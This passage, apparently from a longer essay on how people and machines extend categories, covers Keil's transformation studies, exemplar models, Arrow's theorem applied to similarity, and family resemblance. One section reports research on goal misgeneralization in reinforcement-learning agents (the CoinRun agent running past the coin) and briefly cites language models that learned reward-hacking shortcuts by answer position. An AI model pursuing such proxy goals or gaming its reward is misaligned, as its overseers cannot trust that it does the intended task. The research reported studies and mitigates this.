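The psychologist Frank Keil told children stories in which a thing comes to look like something else. In one, as described by JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, a raccoon is gradually altered until it looks just like a skunk, and implanted glands make it smell like one. In another, a tyre becomes a shoe. The children then said what the thing was now. In JoVE's version, a child who says the raccoon is still a raccoon scores 3, and one who is unsure scores 2.

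Children readily accepted that the tyre had become a shoe. Children of about five mostly said that the raccoon was now a skunk, while those of nine or ten mostly insisted that it was still a raccoon, although it no longer looked or smelled like one.

Younger children can look past appearances in easier tasks. According to *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), a study of how children classify transformed foods and other things, children put more emphasis on the internal properties of natural kinds by the age of four. In a 1986 experiment, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed children pictures of a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird. The blackbird looked more like the bat, but the researchers told the children that it was a bird, like the flamingo. The children tended to guess that its internal organs were like the flamingo's.

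The findings on adults are mixed. In another of Rips's stories, toxic waste makes a bird look like an insect, though it still mates with other birds and has normal young. On average, people rated it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When Zachary Estes and James Hampton repeated the study, they found this split between similarity and category judgments only when the same people made both, and then in fewer than 30% of those people. *Concepts in Human Adults* describes a study with a similar story in which most of the students judged that the bird had really become an insect.

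The question may have two meanings. Philosophers often discuss an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O, and their standard view is that it isn't water. Tobia (2017) argues that people have two sets of criteria for kinds such as water, one based on surface features and the other on deeper causal properties. If so, two people could agree about everything that had happened to the bird and still give different answers.

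### Theories that pick out the features

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity is too flexible to explain why people group things as they do. Something has to select the features that count, and they thought people's background theories did this. By a theory they meant any connected set of beliefs about why things are as they are, scientific or not. Wood and banknotes are both flammable, but people think of flammability as a feature of wood because it matters to their beliefs about wood and how they use it.

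Their best-known example is someone at a party who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. The other guests conclude that this person is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump. Jumping into pools fully clothed is probably not on anyone's list of the typical features of drunk people, and the guests needn't remember an earlier drunk who did it. If a child had been struggling in the water, a rescue would have explained the jump better, and nobody would have thought the person was drunk.

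A defender of similarity could reply that the jumper resembles other drunk people in showing poor judgment. That is true, but the guests see only a jump. They need beliefs about why people jump into pools before they can count it as poor judgment, so they have to explain the jump before they can see the resemblance.

This account seems good for the jumper but less helpful for the coffee vessel. The learner may know that a wide rim lets people dip croissants and that a handle protects their fingers from hot china. She could explain every feature of the vessel and still not know whether it is a cup.

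### How an exemplar model can produce the split

In 2000, Nosofsky and Mark Johansen defended exemplar models against Rips's result and several others. Both the attention weights and the sensitivity, c, can change with the task, so Nosofsky and Johansen suggested that people use a high c when comparing the disc with quarters, because they have learned that quarters hardly vary, and a low c when comparing it with pizzas.

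Suppose someone remembers five quarters, all one inch across, and five pizzas of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 14 inches. Here is what the exemplar model gives for the three-inch disc with three different settings:

| c for quarters | c for pizzas | Summed similarity to quarters | Summed similarity to pizzas | Probability of "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1.42 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
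| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With the same c for both categories, the disc is probably a quarter. Raising c only for quarters makes pizza the more probable category, and the middle row matches the 63% that Rips found.

Nosofsky and Johansen had reasons for this adjustment besides fitting Rips's result. They showed that a person can classify the most new objects correctly by using a lower sensitivity for the more variable category. They also cited experiments by Koen Lamberts, who taught people the faces of two families and then showed them new faces. People seemed to demand a closer likeness when told that a new face belonged to a brother of someone they had learned than when told that it belonged to a cousin.

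This covers only the classifications. To explain why people found the disc more similar to a quarter, Nosofsky and Johansen argue that such judgments don't measure the similarity the model calculates. Their evidence is an experiment by Rips and Allan Collins, who showed people a chart of 100 daily high temperatures from February and August, with a peak for each month. People rated the temperatures between the peaks as most similar to the whole set, but those at the peaks as most likely to belong to it. The exemplar model predicts the second pattern, and Nosofsky and Johansen say no settings would make it produce the first. They infer that people rating similarity must be doing something else.

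That inference depends on how similarity falls with distance. If it falls exponentially, as Nosofsky and Johansen assumed, no settings make the middle temperatures the most similar. In other versions of the model, similarity follows a bell curve, and a low enough sensitivity would make the middle temperatures the most similar.

Their blackbird example raises a different problem. They count the shared name "bird" as a feature, which children rely on heavily when guessing about organs and only a little when guessing about body weight. Children may well guess about organs this way, but they can't use the name to decide whether something is a bird in the first place, because they don't yet have the name to compare.

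### What would count against a similarity account

In the disc example, changing only the value of c for quarters can give "pizza" any probability from 0.09 to almost 1. The model could therefore have matched nearly any result that Rips might have found. If a researcher may refit the weights and sensitivities to each judgment after seeing it, a verdict like this one can't count against the account. The account would then amount only to the claim that people call the disc a pizza because it is more similar to pizzas, under whatever settings make it so.

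Nosofsky and Johansen acknowledged that the exemplar model could fit anything with enough additions after the fact, and that it hadn't predicted some of the key results in advance. They also made the problem harder by setting aside people's direct judgments of similarity, the most obvious check on the model's settings. Hahn and Chater (1998) point out that both rule-based and similarity-based accounts vary widely, which makes it difficult to say what the evidence shows about either. A particular model is easier to test when someone has limited its settings.

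Particular exemplar models sometimes fail. In a 1989 study, Nosofsky and two colleagues told some people which rules to use to classify a set of objects. The exemplar model fitted their answers very badly, and a model of the rules fitted them well. When people chose their own strategies for the same categories, the exemplar model did better. So the exemplar model can't reproduce every pattern in a large set of answers, even with adjustable weights.

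The exemplar model has also passed a test it could have failed. Michael Erickson and Kruschke taught people categories that followed a simple rule with two exceptions. People then put new figures close to an exception into the exception's category 11% of the time, and figures further away 10% of the time, so the nearby example seemed hardly to matter. A model that combined rules with examples fitted the whole set of answers far better than the exemplar model did. But the displays had included numbers showing each figure's measurements, and Nosofsky and Johansen predicted that the exemplar model would do almost as well as the combined one if they removed the numbers.

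They repeated the experiment without them, and the two percentages became 34 and 4. The exemplar model, with three adjustable settings, now accounted for 97.3% of the variation in the answers, compared with 98.5% for the combined model, which had eight. The analysis includes only the 96 of 156 people who had learned the categories reasonably well. This result is still better support than the explanation of the disc, because the prediction came before the data.

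To make the account testable in general, researchers need to set the weights and sensitivities without using the verdicts they want to explain. They could estimate these values from another task, such as one measuring how often the same person confuses the objects, and then keep them fixed. Or they could work out which values would classify the training examples best and use only those in the model.

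For the disc, this would mean teaching people two new categories, one uniform and one varied, and calculating the best sensitivity for each from its examples. The model would then have to predict how people classify an object in between. If people put the object in the uniform category when the model predicted the varied one, or if changing the spread of the examples made no difference, that would count against Nosofsky and Johansen's explanation.

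Another test concerns people with amnesia. *Concepts and categories* (Rips, Smith and Medin, 2012) reviews experiments in which they were much worse than other people at recognising patterns they had seen before, but about as good at classifying new ones. Some psychologists concluded that separate memory systems handle the two tasks. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki explained both results with a single exemplar model by giving people with amnesia a lower sensitivity. Nosofsky and Johansen note that, on this explanation, people with amnesia should classify worse than others when the categories require fine distinctions. If classification has its own undamaged system, they should do just as well. Rips and colleagues think that models combining different strategies are useful and perhaps necessary, so they don't think the exemplar model's success settles the question.

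Fixing the settings in advance would not refute Murphy and Medin. People could treat brothers and cousins differently in Lamberts's experiments only because they already had beliefs about families. An exemplar model can calculate what follows from those beliefs once someone has translated them into a sensitivity setting, but it doesn't supply the beliefs. If theories determine the settings and similarity then produces the verdict, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about cases like the jumper, where people may go straight from an explanation to a verdict without comparing the jumper with anyone else.

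The learner can hold herself to the same standard. Given her numerical scores, the names of her six vessels supported a heavy weight on width, so her model classed the coffee vessel as a bowl. If most people then called it a cup, the model's prediction would be wrong, even if she changed the weight afterwards. But this would test only what people call the vessel. The law sets the size of a quarter, so a three-inch disc isn't one even if everyone says it is. The learner has no comparable standard for how wide a cup can be.

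## Deciding a case that resembles different examples in different respects

The coffee vessel is like a cup in its use and like a bowl in its shape, and the learner has been weighing these similarities against each other. If she doesn't trust her weights, she could try comparing the vessel with the known ones in several respects and choosing whichever it resembles more closely in most of them. She then needs only to rank the known vessels by how closely they resemble it in each respect. She can see that the vessel is closer in width to a rice bowl than to a teacup without knowing how much width matters.

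### How a majority of respects can run in a circle

Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, shows how this can go wrong. On David Lewis's view, you could have grown up in a circus if, in some other possible world, the person most like you overall did so. Morreau imagines three candidates for that person and three respects:

| Respect | Most like you | Next | Least like you |
|---|---|---|---|
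| First | Alfie | Bozo | Coco |
| Second | Bozo | Coco | Alfie |
| Third | Coco | Alfie | Bozo |

Alfie resembles you more than Bozo does in two of three respects, Bozo resembles you more than Coco does in two, and Coco resembles you more than Alfie does in two. Whichever one you pick, another resembles you more closely in most respects. In 1785, Condorcet showed that the majority preferences of voters can form the same kind of cycle.

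Majority comparisons can form a cycle with vessels too. Suppose the coffee vessel is 14 cm wide and holds 500 ml of a hot drink. The learner compares it with a rice bowl (12 cm, 350 ml, for food), a teacup (9 cm, 200 ml, for hot drinks) and a beer mug (8 cm, 570 ml, for cold drinks). In width, the bowl is closest, then the teacup, then the mug. In use, the order is teacup, mug, bowl, and in capacity it is mug, bowl, teacup. By majority, the vessel is more like the bowl than the teacup, more like the teacup than the mug, and more like the mug than the bowl.

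The learner could also avoid weighing by giving a verdict only when one known vessel is at least as close as the others in every respect, but then she would rarely give one. Or she could rank the respects by importance and use each one only to break ties in those above it. This never produces a circle, but nearly every verdict would depend on the top respect alone.

### Arrow's theorem applied to similarity

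The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rules for combining voters' rankings all run into trouble of this kind. Morreau puts respects in the place of voters and known cases in the place of candidates. The conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out for voting, then become:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
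- If one known case is more like the new case than another in every respect, it is more like it overall.
- Which of two known cases is more like the new one overall depends only on how the respects rank those two.
- No respect is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preference between two cases always carries over to the overall ranking.

With at least three known cases and a finite number of respects, no rule meets all five conditions. Morreau concludes that if overall similarity comes from rankings and meets the other conditions, a single respect must determine it.

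A defender of overall similarity could give up a different condition. Suppose there are four known vessels, and in each respect the closest gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on. If their order is A, B, C, D in one respect and B, A, C, D in two others, B wins by 11 points to 10. Now suppose B falls to last place in the first respect. B then has 9 points and loses to A, although the order of A and B is unchanged in every respect. This breaks the fourth condition. Tversky's experiments suggest that people's similarity judgments do depend on the alternatives, so a psychologist might be willing to drop that condition. Dropping it is odder in a rule for what something is, because whether the coffee vessel is a cup or a bowl could then depend on how it compares with a jug.

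The first condition is also open to doubt. Morreau (2013) argues this about the choice between scientific theories in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. Seven theories and two criteria allow more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but in a simple model of science at most 511 of them can occur. Rankings of vessels are restricted in a similar way. If three known vessels differ in width, the middle one can never be the furthest in width from a new vessel. The majority rule can still produce a circle under this restriction, as it does in the example above, where the teacup is in the middle for width and the bowl for capacity. Morreau also proves a related theorem that needs less variety in the rankings.

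### Measuring likeness on a common scale

Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, accept that the theorem rules out building overall similarity from rankings, but they think rankings leave out too much information. In their example, a department hires Alice for her publications, and if she had declined, the job would have gone to the candidate whose record was most like hers. Alice has one book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. Brenda's record seems closer to Alice's. But if Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's would seem closer. The rankings are the same in both cases, with Charlotte closer to Alice in books and Brenda closer in articles, so no rule that uses only these rankings can get both right.

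A weighted sum can give both answers. If a book counts as much as m articles, Brenda is m away from Alice in both cases, while Charlotte is 40 away in the first and 2 away in the second. Any whole number m from 3 to 39 therefore makes Brenda closer to Alice in the first case and Charlotte closer in the second. Kroedel and Huber show that sums of this kind meet numerical versions of Arrow's conditions.

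Numbers alone aren't enough, however, because the answer can depend on the units. In width, the coffee vessel is 2 cm from the rice bowl and 6 cm from the beer mug. In capacity, it is 150 ml from the bowl and 70 ml from the mug. If the learner adds centimetres to millilitres, the totals are 152 for the bowl and 76 for the mug, so the mug is closer. If she measures capacity in litres, they are 2.15 and 6.07, so the bowl is closer. Morreau proves that one respect must still dictate if each respect has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. Amartya Sen had reached a similar result about people's preferences in 1970. Kroedel and Huber's sum avoids this problem because it includes m, the exchange rate between books and articles.

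In their example the rate comes from the department, which presumably has a view about what a book is worth. The learner has less guidance. She could measure how often people confuse two widths or two capacities, as Nosofsky did with size and angle, and use that as a common unit. But this would measure how easily people notice a difference, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to the name. The names of her six vessels did favour width when she used numerical scores, but nearly all of that evidence came from one cereal bowl.

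The learner can also grade each likeness as close, fair or poor, and compare the vessels by their middle grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how grades avoid Arrow's result. In the circular example, each known vessel gets one of each grade, so all three tie. If she also counts the teacup's 9 cm width as close, the teacup has two close grades and wins. So she needs "close" to mean the same for width as for use, which is a less precise form of the exchange rate.

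Morreau doubts that such rates generally exist. One of the examples, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, starts with a book bound in blue morocco leather, which has some likeness to one in red morocco. Changing the blue book's leather to calf makes it less like the red one, and then changing its colour to red doesn't restore the original likeness. Kroedel and Huber reply that this would only show that leather always outweighs colour. That seems a little hasty, because Keynes was suggesting that the two degrees of likeness may not be comparable at all.

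Kroedel and Huber answer another of Morreau's examples better. Suppose someone who resembles you puts on a little weight. Morreau asks how much warmer or cooler this person would have to become to make up for it, and finds it hard to believe that there is an answer. Kroedel and Huber think the answer is merely vague. It is clearer that cooling by 1 °C wouldn't make up for gaining 100 kg than that it wouldn't make up for gaining 1 kg. If weight and temperature couldn't be compared at all, the two claims should be equally unclear. Baldness is similar, since it is easier to judge whether someone with 10 hairs or 10,000 hairs is bald than someone with some number in between.

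So there may well be rough exchange rates. They help with cases at the extremes, but Kroedel and Huber admit that it is difficult to say whether ten articles make up for a book, and the coffee vessel seems similarly difficult. Morreau allows that people may sometimes just decide on a rate. Car enthusiasts, for example, could settle how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean crashed. But Morreau objects that nobody can settle by decision whether some person is you. Names for crockery are surely more like the car, in that people can settle by decision how they apply.

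### What a judge can do

A judge who weighs the respects against each other reaches a verdict on nearly every case, and a close match in one respect can make up for a modest difference in another. But where the examples don't show how much each respect should count against the others, the judge has to decide that.

Ranking the respects strictly is simpler, since the judge only has to know which comes first. The law treats the American quarter much like this, because a silvery colour can't make up for the wrong diameter. For ordinary words, a strict ranking can give silly results. If use always came first, a bucket somebody drank coffee from would be more like a teacup than like any bucket used for mopping.

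The judge could also keep several extensions of the concept and report that the coffee vessel is a cup by use and a bowl by shape. This loses no information, but someone with one shelf for cups and another for bowls still has to choose where to put it. Considering many respects can also produce too many extensions to keep. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends a related policy for training image classifiers. If people disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, the model should learn the proportions of their answers instead of only the most common one. The proportions don't show why people disagree, though. A 60–40 split might mean that people follow two different rules, or that everyone is unsure.

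Finally, the judge can withhold a verdict, but then nobody gets an answer. The judge also has to notice that different similarities support different verdicts. A program that copies the nearest example's label won't detect this conflict, because it gives every case a label.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows what can happen when a trained program meets such a conflict without detecting it. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (neural networks that play the game) by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.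 The researchers then put it in random places.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The successful moments in training were alike in at least three respects: the agent had reached a coin, was at the far right, and was beside a wall. The new levels are cue conflicts, meaning test cases in which similarities that occurred together in training support different answers.

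Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a crude program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.5% of the time. The agent therefore probably collected most of its coins because they were in its path.

Parts of a single agent can extend the training cases differently. The agent in Langosco and colleagues' study had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The component that chose actions seems to have learned to go right, while the critic seems to have learned to associate the wall with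 reward.

The 2026 paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It also occurs outside games. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and language models learned to choose answers by position, even though every training example was factually correct.

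Sometimes neither respect is obviously the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it preferred the matching colour to the matching shape. (Photographs that combine one object's shape with another's texture set image classifiers a similar choice.)

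Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in 108 agents. Each had learned to find one coloured shape, such as a red cross, or first one and then another. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a single score per agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Each agent's choices therefore mostly followed a single ranking, as if it weighed colour against shape in a consistent way, although nothing in the training required this.

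However, the rate depended on more than the goals the agents had learned. Shape usually counted for more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with their line and gem. When two goals shared a feature, the order in which an agent learned them could also change its preferences considerably, so two agents that had learned the same pair could treat a new object differently.

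### Training on cases that separate the respects

The most direct remedy is to train on cases where the similarities conflict. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents went for it much more reliably. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

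The number of conflicts needed varies from task to task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few may not be enough. Suppose a mouse gets a score between 0 and 1 in each maze for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can therefore produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. In their experiments, ordinary training on mazes like these failed until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them. In another game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two 1% of the time was enough.

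Their alternative concentrates training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method selects more of those mazes. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is below 0.01 comes within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mix of mazes. In the experiments, all the regret-based methods worked in the corner mazes when 1% of them separated the cheese from the corner. When the researchers supplied the exact best score for each level, the most advanced method worked in every game, even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals. But that score is hard to estimate, and poor estimates made the same method do worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

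These methods make good use of rare conflicts, but they depend on the reward being right in those cases. Somebody must already have decided that the mouse should go to the cheese and not the corner.

### Learning several extensions and then asking

Another approach is to find the competing extensions first and ask a person to choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces its method, DivDis, with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relied on the animal and one that relied on the background would both label every training picture correctly. A labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

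DivDis trains one network with several "heads", which share most of the network but give separate answers. It also needs new pictures without labels, such as a mixture of both animals in both settings. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

errors on the labelled pictures + λ₁ × mutual information between the heads + λ₂ × imbalance in each head's answers

λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the last two terms. Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's answer to a new picture helps predict another's, and it is zero if the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving nearly every new picture the same label.

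Suppose the learner did this with her vessels, and the new ones were divided equally among four kinds: narrow for drinking, narrow for eating, wide for drinking and wide for eating. If one head classified by shape and the other by use, each head would give each of its two answers half the time. Each pair of answers would occur a quarter of the time (½ × ½), so the heads would be independent. No other pair of the four rules that fit her six examples is independent. The heads would disagree about the coffee vessel, so she would ask somebody what it is called. The answer would also decide between the heads for every other vessel on which they disagree.

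In one test of DivDis, the training pictures always showed water birds against water and land birds against land. DivDis got 82.4% right on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. With four labelled pictures from the new mixture of birds and backgrounds, it did better than two other methods did with 128.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun under the name "concept extrapolation". Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their algorithm then produced two hypotheses, one that the reward had been for getting the coin and the other that it had been for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward. They also tested a "prudent" version that pursued both goals equally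 without asking anyone.

| Player | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% |
| Agent with the person's answer | 71.7% |

One answer from a person clearly improved performance, and even hedging between the goals worked better than settling on the wrong one. Still, the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper gives little detail on the hard part, which is how the algorithm arrives at the two hypotheses.

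Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, that whether methods like DivDis find the right hypothesis depends a lot on the unlabelled cases. If all the new vessels were wide ones for drinking or narrow ones for eating, the shape head and the use head would always give opposite answers. They would then be as dependent on each other as two identical heads, so DivDis would avoid them. Another method, D-BAT, rewards disagreement, so it does best in this situation and badly with an even mixture. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mixture.

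Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from learning more than two hypotheses. They also prove that variety among hypotheses guarantees very little. Suppose two new vessels are both cups. Three hypotheses might label them cup and bowl, bowl and cup, and bowl and bowl. Any two of these differ on at least one vessel, but none labels both correctly. In general, for n new cases with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses, any two of which differ on at least half the cases, though none is right about more than half.

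In practice two hypotheses are often enough because the network already tends to use certain features, and these happen to include the one people had in mind. The choice of network therefore matters, and on standard image tests, replacing the best network with the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points. Asking for a label can settle which of the learned extensions to use, but it can't add one that the network didn't learn.

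Disagreement between heads can also be a reason to withhold a verdict. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a system for aerial and satellite images. Its heads learn to agree on clear training images and disagree on blurred ones, so disagreement about a new image is a sign that it is unfamiliar. Unlike DivDis, this system needs no images from the new situation. But its training doesn't teach the heads to disagree about sharp images, so heads trained this way could all judge a sharp picture of a cow in the desert by its background and confidently agree that it is a camel.

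Even when the heads classify a case differently and someone supplies a label, the result can depend on who supplies it. Anyone who knows animals will say that the cow in the desert is a cow. But a French speaker would call the coffee vessel a "bowl", and the program would keep the head that classifies by shape. Someone else might call it a "cup", in which case the program would keep the head that classifies by use.

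## Extending a concept again and again: family resemblance, chaining and drift

Once someone tells the learner that the coffee vessel is a bowl, she has a seventh example, which can change what she calls the next vessel. On the invented scores for width and use for drinking, the coffee vessel is at (7, 9). Suppose she sees a narrower vessel at (5.5, 9). With equal weights, the closest of her original six vessels is a cup, 1.25 away. But the coffee vessel is 0.75 away, so by the nearest-neighbour rule the new vessel is a bowl too.

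If she keeps storing her verdicts, her concept of a bowl can drift far from where it started. Suppose four more coffee vessels arrive, with widths of 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3. Each is closer to the one before it than to any known cup, so she calls them all bowls. Yet the last one, at (3, 9), is the average of the three cups she started with.

Linguists call this kind of growth chaining, because each new member is added for its similarity to an earlier one. Chaining can make a category drift away from the cases it began with.

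### What games have in common

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games all have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it doesn't win anything. Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games, only "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He called these similarities family resemblances, because some members of a family may share a nose and others a walk or a temperament, even if no trait is common to all of them.

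He thought concepts also grow in this way. People call a new kind of number a number because it is directly related to several things they already call numbers, and so indirectly related to the rest. He compared this to spinning a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

The philosopher Bernard Suits later challenged the example by proposing that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition fits patience and golf quite well, but it is harder to see what the obstacle is in ring-a-ring-a-roses. Even if Suits was right, people had been using the word "game" competently without knowing the definition, and they keep finding new things to apply it to. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, point out that the category now includes a huge variety of computer games and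 has no sharp boundary with sports or pastimes.

### Scoring family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned Wittgenstein's idea into something psychologists could measure. They described it as a set of items like AB, BC, CD and DE, where each item shares an element with another but no element belongs to all four. To score an item, they counted how many members of the category had each of its attributes and added up the counts. Here is the calculation for five games, with an invented list of attributes:

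| Game | Attributes, with the number of these games that have each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | several players (3), a winner (2), cards (2) | 7 |
| Tennis | several players (3), a winner (2), a ball (2) | 7 |
| Ring-a-ring-a-roses | several players (3), singing (1) | 4 |
| Patience | cards (2) | 2 |
| Throwing a ball against a wall | a ball (2) | 2 |

No attribute on the list belongs to all five games. Patience and the child's game of throwing a ball share none of them, but patience shares cards with poker, poker shares players and a winner with tennis, and tennis shares a ball with the child's game.

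The scores depend on which attributes are listed. If somebody adds "one person can do it alone", patience and throwing a ball each go up to 4 and now share an attribute. Rosch and Mervis therefore asked 400 students to list attributes for the members of six categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 members in each category. Each student was given six items and had a minute and a half for each. Two judges then removed clearly false attributes and filled in obvious gaps.

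Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. These ratings closely matched the family resemblance scores, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Chairs and sofas were rated the most typical furniture, while vases and telephones were among the least typical. A later experiment with pictures of cars, lamps and other everyday objects gave correlations from 0.69 to 0.94.

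The students' lists also support Wittgenstein's view that the members of a category need not share a common feature. In two of the six categories, no attribute belonged to all 20 members. In each of the other four, only one did, and it was often true of things outside the category too, as "you eat it" is true of bread as well as fruit. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, compared with two for the five least typical. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category must have a common feature, even when they can't name one, because they think of its typical members, which do have a lot in common.

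This is strong evidence about which members seem typical, but much weaker evidence about what gets into a category, because you have to know the members before you can calculate the score. A telephone scores low as furniture, but it has a score only because it was already on the list of furniture. The pattern AB, BC, CD, DE could also continue with EF and FG, and nothing in the pattern determines where it should stop.

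### Three discs with two colours each

Requiring every member of a category to resemble every other member would prevent long chains, but the members might still have no property in common. Goodman argues against a version of this requirement with an example of three discs. One is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

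Goodman was criticizing philosophers who hoped to define qualities such as redness by resemblance alone. They would start with particular things and a relation of resemblance, which holds between two things when they share a quality. They would then identify each quality with a group whose members all resemble each other and which leaves out nothing that resembles them all. The three discs form such a group, though no single quality is common to all three.

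A second group has three discs, one red and blue, one red and yellow, and one red and green. Every pair in this group also shares exactly one colour, so a complete table of which discs resemble which would be the same for both groups. But a new disc that is half red and half white resembles all three discs in the second group and only two in the first. Knowing how the old cases resemble each other therefore isn't enough to tell how a new case will compare with them.

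An exemplar model can handle this because it compares the new disc directly with each stored disc. But those comparisons don't show whether all the discs share a feature, such as being partly red, or whether different pairs are alike in different ways. To find out whether every member must be partly red, a learner has to look at the colours themselves.

### How the order of arrival changes the verdict

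The bowls that turned into the average cup showed how far a chain can go. Where it goes can also depend on which case comes first. Suppose cases differ in only one respect, which the learner measures from 0 to 10. Category A has one example at 0, and category B has one at 10. Three new cases arrive at 4, 6 and 7.5. She classifies each by the nearest-neighbour rule and then stores it as a new example of its category.

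If they arrive in the order 4, 6, 7.5, all three become A:

- 4 is 4 away from the A at 0 and 6 away from the B at 10, so it is A.
- 6 is 2 away from the new A at 4 and 4 away from the B at 10, so it is A.
- 7.5 is 1.5 away from the new A at 6 and 2.5 away from the B at 10, so it is A.

In the order 7.5, 6, 4, they all become B. The case at 7.5 is closer to 10 than to 0, the case at 6 is then only 1.5 away from a B, and the case at 4 is 2 away from a B and 4 away from the only A. Here are the verdicts for every possible order:

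| Order of arrival | Verdict on 4 | Verdict on 6 | Verdict on 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7.5 | A | A | A |
| 4, 7.5, 6 | A | B | B |
| 6, 4, 7.5 | B | B | B |
| 6, 7.5, 4 | B | B | B |
| 7.5, 4, 6 | B | B | B |
| 7.5, 6, 4 | B | B | B |
| Any order, if only the original two examples count | A | B | B |

So two learners who start with the same examples, judge similarity in the same respect and apply the same rule can see the same three cases and disagree about all of them.

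Replacing the stored cases with averages doesn't remove the problem if the averages move. Suppose a prototype model includes each new member in its category's average. It classifies the case at 4 as A if that case comes first. If the case comes after those at 7.5 and 6, B's average has fallen to 7.83, which is 3.83 away, and the model classifies the case as B by a small margin.

In the exemplar model, naming also depends on chance, so even learners who meet the cases in the same order may end up with different categories. With a sensitivity of 1, a learner who meets the cases in the order 4, 6, 7.5 and picks each name with the probability given by the model will call all three A about 59% of the time.

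She could avoid the effect of order by waiting until she has all the cases and always classifying the one closest to a stored example first. She would then classify 7.5, 6 and 4, in that order, all as B. But suppose there is also a case at 2. It is only 2 away from the A at 0, so she would classify it first, as A. She would then classify 4, 6 and 7.5, in that order, as A too. One extra case near one end changes the classification of a case near the other, and she can never be sure that she has all the cases.

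Counting only the original examples is the only method here whose verdicts don't depend on which other cases come up. For the learner, those examples are the six vessels from her lesson. It is less clear what they would be for a whole language, because her teacher's cups were once new cases to somebody, and no English speaker remembers the first things called cups.

### An aeroplane as a bird or a house

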